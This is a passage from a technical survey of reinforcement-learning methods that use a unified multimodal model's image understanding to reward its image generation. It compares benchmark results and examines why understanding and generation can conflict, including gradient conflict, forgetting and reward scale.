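Training X-Omni on 50,000 text prompts, with no images or outside scorers, raised its GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.81 and its GenEval++ score from 0.28 to 0.40. On GenEval++, scores improved most for prompts that combine position and number, from 0.15 to 0.53, while scores for simple counting fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

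To check that the reward depends on details, Pan and colleagues removed words for number, colour and position from the prompts and scored the same images again. The reward fell, and it fell most without the position words. But removing words also changes how predictable the remaining words are, so replacing "left" with "right" would test more directly whether the reward depends on what the image shows.

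Understanding didn't clearly benefit. Scores fell slightly on five of six general benchmarks, including MMBench (73.9 to 73.5), and the total on MMT-Bench rose only from 49.8 to 49.9. Pan and colleagues highlight gains of 1 to 5 points on five fine-grained skills in MMT-Bench, but since the total barely changed, other skills must have got worse.

They also trained a weaker checkpoint of X-Omni that understood images about as well but scored only 0.21 on GenEval. Its score rose to about 0.50, a much larger gain. They conclude that the method works best when a model understands images much better than it draws them. The weaker model also had more room to improve, so other rewards might have produced the same pattern.

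#### Likelihoods in both directions

SUDER, a method from 2025, uses likelihoods to reward both tasks. When the model draws from a prompt, the reward is the likelihood of the prompt given the picture, much as in GvU. When the model describes a picture, the reward is the likelihood of that picture given the description. This resembles UAE's reward, except that the model calculates how probable the existing image tokens are instead of drawing a new picture.

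Using a model's understanding and drawing to reward each other is simple for an autoregressive model such as Janus-Pro, but much harder for a flow-matching model. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which SUDER raised the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 80% to 84% on GenEval and from 79.2 to 80.1 on MMBench. Its score on SEED-Bench, another understanding test, fell from 72.1 to 71.9.

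### Agreement between a model's own answers

Thawkar and colleagues' method starts from 10,000 images without captions, questions or answers. It adds three small sets of trainable weights to a frozen unified model: a Proposer that writes questions about an image, a Solver that answers them, and a Generator that draws.

The Solver answers each question seven times, with the instruction worded differently each time, and earns a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. The Proposer earns more for questions of medium difficulty. If five of the seven answers are "three" and two are "four", their entropy is about 0.60, compared with zero when all seven agree. The Solver can be uncertain even when its answers are identical, so the method also measures how uncertain it was about the first five tokens of its answer.

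To train the Generator, the Solver describes a real image and the Generator draws from that description. The Solver then answers the same questions about both images. Most of the reward depends on how well the answers match and how similar the original description is to a description of the new picture. This avoids a trained reward model, though the comparison of descriptions uses frozen similarity scores, including CLIP-style ones for some models.

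The same procedure improved three models with different kinds of generator. Bagel rose from 55.3 to 58.8 on MMMU and from 82% to 85% on GenEval. An ablation on another model, BLIP3o, separates the two halves of training:

| What training updated | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BLIP3o) | 50.6 | 84% |
| Proposer and Solver | 52.5 | 83% |
| Generator | 50.6 | 86% |
| All three | 52.8 | 87% |

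Training each skill alone produced most of the gain in that skill. Thawkar and colleagues attribute the extra point on GenEval to a better Solver, which gives the Generator more accurate rewards. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Training only the Proposer and Solver doesn't change the Generator's weights, yet the GenEval score still changed by a point, so a difference of that size may be noise.

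### Rewarding an image for helping with an answer

Understanding can also supply a reward for drawing, based on whether the model answers a question correctly. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to blurred, noisy or badly compressed photographs. Bagel first reasons about the damaged image, then either answers directly or generates a clearer version before answering. If the answer is right, GRPO reinforces both the text and the denoising steps that produced any intermediate image. BRAID rewards intermediate images in a similar way, but CLEAR does not score their quality separately.

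Correctness makes up 75% of the reward, format 10%, and the decision to draw 15%. An outside language model judges correctness. The drawing component favours drawing followed by a correct answer and penalises a wrong answer without drawing.

Bagel didn't use its drawing ability this way on its own, so Hao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 24,000 examples. Normally, a decoder turns the generated image into pixels and a vision encoder reads them. CLEAR skips both steps and passes the generator's compressed representation directly to the language model. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, and "damaged" means the most severe of three damage levels.

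| Training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bagel) | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, with the detour | 70.1 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, without the detour | 70.3 | 65.0 |

Fine-tuning provided most of the improvement, and GRPO added 1.9 points on damaged images. Hao and colleagues say the detour blocks credit for the answer from reaching the generator, because gradients can't pass through the frozen decoder and encoder. But GRPO doesn't need those gradients, since it can reinforce denoising steps using the answer's advantage alone. The direct connection may help because it gives the text loss a second way to adjust the shared weights.

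Another test shows that the generated image matters. When Hao and colleagues kept the trained model's reasoning format but replaced the generated representation with that of the original damaged image, the average score fell from 65.0 to 62.1. The trained model also draws more often when the damage is severe, for about 5% of lightly damaged images and 36% of severely damaged ones.

After GRPO, the intermediate images scored better on three automatic measures of sharpness and distortion that weren't part of the reward. None of these measures compares the result with the undamaged photograph, so sharp but invented detail could also improve these scores.

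### Does a model that judges itself repeat its own errors?

If a model can't tell left from right, it may draw a cat on the wrong side of a dog and then score the picture as correct. This concern applies most strongly to GvU, SUDER and *Ask, Solve, Generate*, where the model's own reading of an image determines most of the reward. UAE and ReasonUni compare the result with a real or target image, and CLEAR checks answers against known ones, so a mistake is more likely to lower the reward.

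The scissors picture from AlphaGRPO is an example of poor self-judgement, because Bagel identified the misplaced shadow only after Huang and colleagues stated in the prompt that there were mistakes. This is only one picture, but Bagel could detect the fault, so the initial failure came from a bias towards approval.

GRPO can still work with some of that bias because it compares images within a group. Suppose a model approves 95% of its correct images and 85% of its flawed ones. A correct image still receives 0.10 more reward on average, so training slowly favors correct images. If the model approves every image in a group, the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. Training reinforces an error only where the model approves flawed images more often than correct ones.

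GvU doesn't ask the model to approve the picture, but its reward would probably miss the shadow too, because a shadow that the prompt doesn't mention has little effect on the probability of the prompt's words. The reward can also miss a fault that the prompt does cover. For example, a language model can predict "red" after "a stop sign painted" without using the picture. And because drawing and reading share weights, training can change how the model scores pictures as well as how it draws them, unless a frozen copy does the scoring. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The gains on GenEval are stronger evidence because separate object detectors measured them. They suggest that X-Omni could recognise many mistakes it still made when drawing.

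Agreement between answers is a riskier reward because nothing outside the model corrects wrong answers. If the Solver answers "two" all seven times for a photograph of three birds, it gets full credit for agreement. If it also describes the photograph as showing two birds, the Generator may draw two. The answers for the two images would then match, and the model would be rewarded again for the same mistake.

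Such training strengthens whatever answer is already more likely. If each of seven answers to a yes-or-no question has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time, but with a 40% chance each, that falls to 29%. In practice, the seven answers come from the same model and tend to share mistakes, so a majority vote corrects fewer of them. The gains on MMMU, which has a human-made answer key, suggest that the most common answer was right often enough to help. Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that the Solver's quality limits the method. When they trained all of BLIP3o's weights on these rewards, the model scored 50.2 on MMMU and 83% on GenEval, slightly below where it started.

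Telling Bagel to look for mistakes could make it a stricter judge, but AlphaGRPO uses that instruction only to produce corrections. A separate judge scores the results, so Bagel can't raise its reward by approving its own work.

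## When do understanding and generation help each other, and when do they conflict?

When image training lowers a model's question-answering score, there are at least four possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. The usual explanation is that the two tasks pull the model's weights in opposite directions. The model may also forget a skill that training no longer covers, or lose image features that one task needs and the other doesn't. Or it may learn mostly from the task with larger rewards or gradients.

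| Cause | What to measure | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed gradients | Cosine between the two tasks' gradients on shared weights, over many batches | It is clearly negative, and removing the opposed part helps the weaker skill |
| Forgetting | Score on the untrained skill, with and without some of its data in training | The loss disappears when the data return |
| Discarded features | Accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features | The classifier can no longer recover the information |
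| Unequal scales | Spread of each reward within the group, and length of each gradient | Rescaling alone restores the weaker skill |

### The four causes

#### Opposed gradients

Suppose the two tasks share just two parameters. The direction that most improves the answers is *g*_u = (3, 4), and the direction that most improves the drawings is *g*_g = (5, −12). The cosine of the angle between them is

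$$\cos(g_u,g_g)=\frac{3\times5+4\times(-12)}{5\times13}=-\frac{33}{65}\approx-0.51$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two tasks' gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Here the two gradients add up to (8, −8). The dot product of this sum with *g*_u is 24 − 32 = −8, so a small step along the sum makes the answers worse, although it improves the drawings.

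Measurements on real models give different results. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) trained Janus-Pro with DPO on both tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0001 and was negative in 47.5% of batches, as expected for unrelated directions. Gradients from two batches of the understanding task had an average cosine of 0.040, so the measurement could detect agreement where it existed.

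*Beyond Layers* (2026) splits the drawing gradient by layer and by position in the image, and finds cosines as low as −0.42 in Show-o and −0.37 in Janus-Pro-7B. These are the lowest values on a large grid, so the average can still be near zero even when there is strong local conflict. The two papers also use different training objectives.

Even when the understanding and generation gradients conflict, the conflict may not predict final performance. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to draw 5-by-5 coloured grids and answer questions about them. Across 63 runs and seven ways of combining the gradients, conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the average of the final understanding and generation scores, and the confidence interval included zero. When they removed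 progressively more of the opposing gradient component, the final scores stayed about the same.

MGDA, which uses the same shortest-vector rule as MARBLE, produced the best-aligned gradients, with an average cosine of 0.12, but the lowest understanding score, 39% compared with 63% for a plain sum. The drawing gradient was much smaller than the understanding gradient in this test, so the shortest combination probably consisted almost entirely of the drawing gradient.

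The experiment used a toy model trained on a laptop. Its gradients were nearly at right angles to each other under most methods, so there was little conflict to remove. The result can't rule out harm from the stronger local conflicts in *Beyond Layers*, but it shows that a better cosine between gradients is not, by itself, evidence of a better model.

#### Forgetting

Further training on something else can make a model forget earlier skills, even without a second objective. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) fine-tuned unified models on seven image-understanding tasks in sequence. Scores on the earlier tasks fell by 4.7 points for Bagel and 10.4 for Chameleon. The models' ability to draw newly taught visual concepts largely collapsed, while their general drawing ability fell by at most 5.8 points, so skills learned late seem to be the easiest to lose.

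A single fine-tuning run may not reveal the damage that further runs cause. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B with low-rank adapters and found that one run left the untrained skills intact. Three runs in a row destroyed the skill learned one run earlier and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to between ten and a hundred or more times the original. Reinforcement learning is often done in stages too, so testing only after the first stage isn't enough.

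When training on image generation alone damages understanding, the cause could be forgetting or opposed gradients between the two tasks. Recovery after restoring some understanding data doesn't show which, because that data would both reduce forgetting and counteract an opposed gradient. If the gradients are strongly opposed, training on both tasks should leave at least one skill below its single-task score. Neither skill fell below its score in CoRL's pilot, which makes forgetting the likelier explanation.

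#### Discarded features

A model often has to identify and locate objects to answer a question about an image, but to generate an image it usually predicts codes or compressed values that a decoder turns into pixels. Training it to predict these might do little for the features it uses to answer questions, or even degrade them. UAE's drop in performance on text-heavy images is an example, because its generator garbled letters and so training did not reward the model for preserving them.

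In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in pretraining. They trained several models from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, with different targets for image generation. One model predicted ordinary discrete image codes. Another predicted the features of SigLIP2, the vision encoder that the model also used for answering questions. A control received the same extra images but learned only to caption them.

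Learning to generate images improved understanding whether the model predicted codes or features. The average over nine tests, including charts, counting and locating objects, was 45.7 for the control, 51.8 for the model that predicted codes and 52.6 for the one that predicted features. Ordinary codes provided 6.2 of the 7.0 points gained with features, though Zhou and colleagues stress the advantage of features.

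They found the same pattern when they froze each model and trained a simple classifier to recover object regions from its features. The overlap with the true regions was 23.2% for the control, 24.6% for the model that predicted codes and 27.6% for the full feature-predicting method. So predicting codes did not erase this information, but predicting features preserved more of it.

#### Unequal scales

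Rao and Rachuri found that the gradients differed much more clearly in length than in direction. The drawing gradient was about 14 times as long as the answering gradient in the larger Janus-Pro and 11 times as long in the smaller one. If the two gradients are at right angles and the ratio is 14, their sum points only about 4° away from the drawing gradient, so the model hardly learns from the answers.

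Most of the imbalance comes from the difference in output length. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole output, which is 576 tokens for an image and about 30 to 100 for an answer. The usual GRPO objective averages over the steps of each output, so length should cause less imbalance there. However, GRPO can also become imbalanced when the trainer adds rewards with unequal spreads before normalising.

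Rescaling the gradients helped less than the diagnosis suggests. In Rao and Rachuri's experiments, training on answers alone raised the answering score by 0.26 on a 6-point scale. Plain joint training removed that gain (−0.01), and three ways of balancing the gradients recovered only 0.01 to 0.04, which could be chance. DPO also failed to improve drawing even when it was the only task, so the large drawing gradient was mostly noise, which balancing could reduce but not turn into a useful signal.

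### R3: making drawing depend on understanding

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, call the conflict an optimisation dilemma. When they fine-tuned a model on either task alone, it got worse at the other, and training on a mixture of the two gave only negligible gains. They conclude that the tasks compete for the model's capacity. But forgetting would explain the single-task results equally well, and the weak gains from the mixture show only that the tasks didn't help each other much.

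The proposed remedy, Reason-Reflect-Refine (R3), makes understanding a step in image generation. Bagel first writes a plan and generates a draft image. It then compares the draft with the prompt and writes either an editing instruction, which it uses to revise the image, or a statement that no further edit is needed. It can repeat the comparison and revision several times.

#### Rewards for each stage

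R3 trains the stages separately with GRPO because using a single reward at the end of the whole sequence was too noisy and led to much lower rewards in training. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores how well an image matches its prompt, from 0 to 1. In the first stage, the image receives that score as its reward, and the plan receives the same score plus a reward for correct format.

The second stage starts from drafts produced in the first, about a fifth of them perfect. If the draft scored *V*₀ and the new image scores *V*₁, the reward is

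$$C=\begin{cases}V_1-V_0 & \text{if } V_0<1\\ 1 \text{ for stopping, otherwise } 0 & \text{if } V_0=1\end{cases}$$

R3 rewards a refinement by how much it changes the draft's score, *V*₀, and adds a format reward for the written reflection. Before the format reward, raising a draft from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.2, and lowering it to 0.5 earns −0.1. But if every refinement in a group starts from the same draft, *V*₀ is the same for all of them, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. R3 can then reinforce a failed refinement, which AlphaGRPO's rule prevents. R3's reward for stopping at a perfect image is the part that does change the comparison within a group.

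#### Results on both skills

The generation scores below come from GenEval++. To measure understanding, Ye and colleagues built two tests from generated images. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions about an image's contents, and in the other it judges whether an image matches its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reference answers, and humans checked them.

| Model | Drawing | Questions | Judging the match |
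|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.371 | 86.5% | 60.6% |
| Trained on the first stage only | 0.593 | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| R3 | 0.689 | 89.6% | 73.4% |

The extra rounds alone don't explain the better drawings. Untrained Bagel scored only 0.439 with the same procedure, however many rounds it used. After training, it scored 0.675 with one round of refinement and 0.689 with two. The model stopped at the first draft for 45% of prompts. Each further round took 25 to 35 seconds on one GPU, compared with 20 to 25 for the draft.

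Training on the reflection step helped understanding. The first stage alone barely changed understanding overall and lowered accuracy on counting questions from 79.3% to 76.1%, while full R3 raised counting accuracy to 84.6%. The largest gain, in judging whether an image matches its prompt, is the least surprising because the reflection step practises that skill.

The gains were also narrow. Training only on counting prompts raised the accuracy of judging counts from 62.7% to 71.3%, but accuracy on colour stayed at 60.6%, and accuracy on position and size only rose from 80.8% to 81.5%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned understanding specific to each domain. R3 therefore shows that training on image generation can improve a related visual skill, but these tests don't measure whether it preserves a model's wider ability to answer questions.

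### Which reinforcement learning papers test understanding?

Standard understanding benchmarks would settle that question. Of nine methods meant to improve both skills, eight have results on these benchmarks: CoRL, UniRL, LVRPO, UAE's Unified-GRPO, ReasonUni, GvU, SUDER and *Ask, Solve, Generate*. The ninth, R3, has results only on its own two understanding tests.

These nine do not represent the whole field. Papers on methods aimed only at better images, such as T2I-R1, have less reason to test understanding, so a larger share of them probably omits it. Damage to understanding is also most likely to go unnoticed in these methods. Among the eight, GvU is one of the cleanest tests of how image rewards affect understanding, because it used no other reward. Most of its general understanding scores slipped.

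### Evidence from pretraining and fine-tuning

Supervised training allows closer comparisons, because researchers can train the same model on understanding, generation, or both. The results may not carry over to GRPO, which usually makes smaller changes to a model that can already do both.

#### How sharing parameters changes the result

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, started from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained it to read and draw raw pixels. With no pretrained vision encoder or image tokeniser, any change in visual skill had to come from the training itself. They compared three designs:

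- In the dense design, one set of weights processes everything.
- The second design keeps text in the language model and sends all image tokens, whether for reading or drawing, to a new branch.
- The third design sends only the tokens of images being drawn to the new branch. The language model handles text and the images it reads.

The table gives averages for text and chart reading and for vision-centred tasks, followed by two drawing benchmarks and HPSv3. "Separate" means a different model was trained on each task.

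| Design | Training | Text and charts | Vision-centred | GenEval2 | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Separate | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 79.1 | 7.05 |
| Dense | Joint | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 78.1 | 5.92 |
| Split by text and image | Separate | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 7.72 |
| Split by text and image | Joint | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 83.1 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Joint | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 82.3 | 7.90 |

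Joint training improved understanding and hurt generation in the dense design, but hurt understanding and improved generation when all image tokens shared a new branch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained language weights favour understanding in the first case, and that generation dominates the new branch in the second. Which ability suffered therefore depended on the architecture as well as the tasks. In the dense design, the images mainly became less attractive, since GenEval2 scores hardly changed.

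Splitting by task gave good scores on both understanding and generation. However, the comparison has no single-task versions of that design, so it doesn't show that each task improved the other. The design was also trained to reconstruct partly hidden images, which made up 20% of its training mixture.

#### Tasks that share knowledge

Wu and colleagues then used the third design to train on pairs of related tasks. Learning to draw and edit geometry diagrams raised accuracy on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, from 59.9% to 65.4%. Training on written descriptions made from the same drawing examples raised it to 63.6%, so over half of the gain could come from the extra examples rather than from drawing. On a second geometry test, descriptions did slightly better than drawing (73.9% versus 73.4%).

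Joint training on vector graphics, which are pictures written as code, improved both tasks. The score for turning a picture into code rose from 80.6 to 81.7, and the score for turning code into a picture rose from 80.2 to 86.5. In three-dimensional spatial tasks, such as predicting the view after a camera moves, joint training improved every image-generation measure and eight of nine understanding scores. The ninth, on ViewSpatial, fell from 58.8 to 58.1.

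Finally, they compared a single model that both works out an edit and carries it out against a pair of models that split those two steps. All three started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same editing examples. The single model scored higher than the pair on RISEBench (18.9 to 16.7) and KRIS-Bench (68.3 to 66.5), but lower on RISEBench's logical edits (9.4 to 11.8), so combining the steps doesn't help with every kind of reasoning.

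#### Unified models and their base models

Results from finished models are less encouraging. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unified models with understanding-only base models on 3,000 questions, chosen because drawing might help answer them. When the models answered directly, 13 of 17 scored below their base. Among the closest matches, UAE scored 1.5 points below Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and MammothModa2 scored 7.8 points below Qwen3-VL-8B.

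Other pairs are less closely matched. Bagel scored 2.5 points above its assigned base, LLaVA-OneVision, but Bagel's developers built it from the language model Qwen2.5, so the gap could reflect different training data. JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical results in all seven categories, so at least one set is probably wrong.

Wen and colleagues reject forgetting as the cause because these models trained on large understanding datasets alongside images. Forgetting is still possible, though, since the new data may cover less than the base model's training data did. They also didn't test whether restoring the original data would close the gap.

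Scores on some spatial and illusion tasks improved despite the overall decline. Compared with LLaVA-OneVision, Show-o2 gained 5.0 points on a selection of these tasks and Bagel gained 3.2. Drawing intermediate pictures before answering usually lowered scores, and it helps only if the model can draw each step correctly. It raised Bagel's accuracy on mazes from 2% to 28% but cut Ovis-U1's from 13% to 0.3%.

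#### Can a model put into words what it learned by drawing?

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested transfer with 350 invented facts. For example, they trained a model to draw "Arvenbrock's jersey" using pictures of a shirt with the number 10, with captions that didn't mention the number. They then asked it in text what number was on the jersey.

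| Model | Correct in a drawing | Correct in text | Text, after examples linking the two | Drawing first, then answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Random guessing would score 16.0%, so only SenseNova-U1 beat chance after training on drawing alone. Its lead came largely from questions with two possible answers. SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave the number correctly in text.

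For the last two columns, Li and colleagues trained the models on examples that combined a question, a drawing and an answer for half of the entities, then tested them on the other half. After this training, the models could express more of their knowledge in words, and letting them draw before answering helped further. In GLM-Omni, accuracy fell from 26.9% to 13.7% when the drawings in the training examples no longer counted towards the loss.

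Knowledge learned from text also transferred poorly to image generation. Colasurdo and colleagues taught Janus-Pro Welsh from text, and this closed only 3% of the gap between its drawings from Welsh and English prompts. Sharing weights between understanding and generation therefore doesn't guarantee that what a model learns in one carries over to the other. An image reward could teach a model to draw something correctly without improving its answers about it.

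### Ways to reduce conflict

Freezing one part of the model, as in UniWorld-V1, is the surest protection against conflict, but the frozen part can't improve, and the generator has to work with its output as it is. SepGRPO trains the two parts alternately, so both can improve, but never at the same time.

Separate adapters are a lighter version of the same idea. Rao and Rachuri trained one small set of added weights for answering and another for drawing. This prevents interference, but the system has to identify each task in advance and load the right set, which is awkward for a model that alternates between text and images.

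Separating parameters inside one network keeps both skills available at once. Bagel does this but requires twice the storage. *Uni-X* (2025) separates only the two ends of the network and shares the middle. Greater separation reduces how much one task can learn directly from the other, and Wu and colleagues' second design shows that a split in the wrong place can make understanding worse. Separation is incomplete in models such as Bagel, whose parts share attention.

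Gradient projection does not change the architecture. PCGrad, a common version, acts only when the cosine between the two gradients is negative, and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the two-parameter example, (3, 4) becomes about (3.98, 1.66) and (5, −12) becomes (8.96, −6.72). A small enough step along their sum, (12.94, −5.06), now improves both tasks.

Projection methods such as PCGrad have to compute a separate gradient for each task and discard part of each one, and they can't correct a difference in the gradients' lengths. In Rao and Rachuri's experiments, where the gradients were already at right angles, PCGrad failed to preserve the gain in answering. In Jiang, Luo and colleagues' grid world, it reached 64.1% on understanding, compared with 63.0% for a plain sum of the gradients.

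GRPO estimates each gradient from a small group of samples, so the estimates are noisy. Even if two tasks don't conflict on average, their gradients can have a negative cosine similarity in a single batch, and gradient projection would then discard some useful signal. Averaging the cosine similarity over many batches before projecting would show whether the conflict persists.
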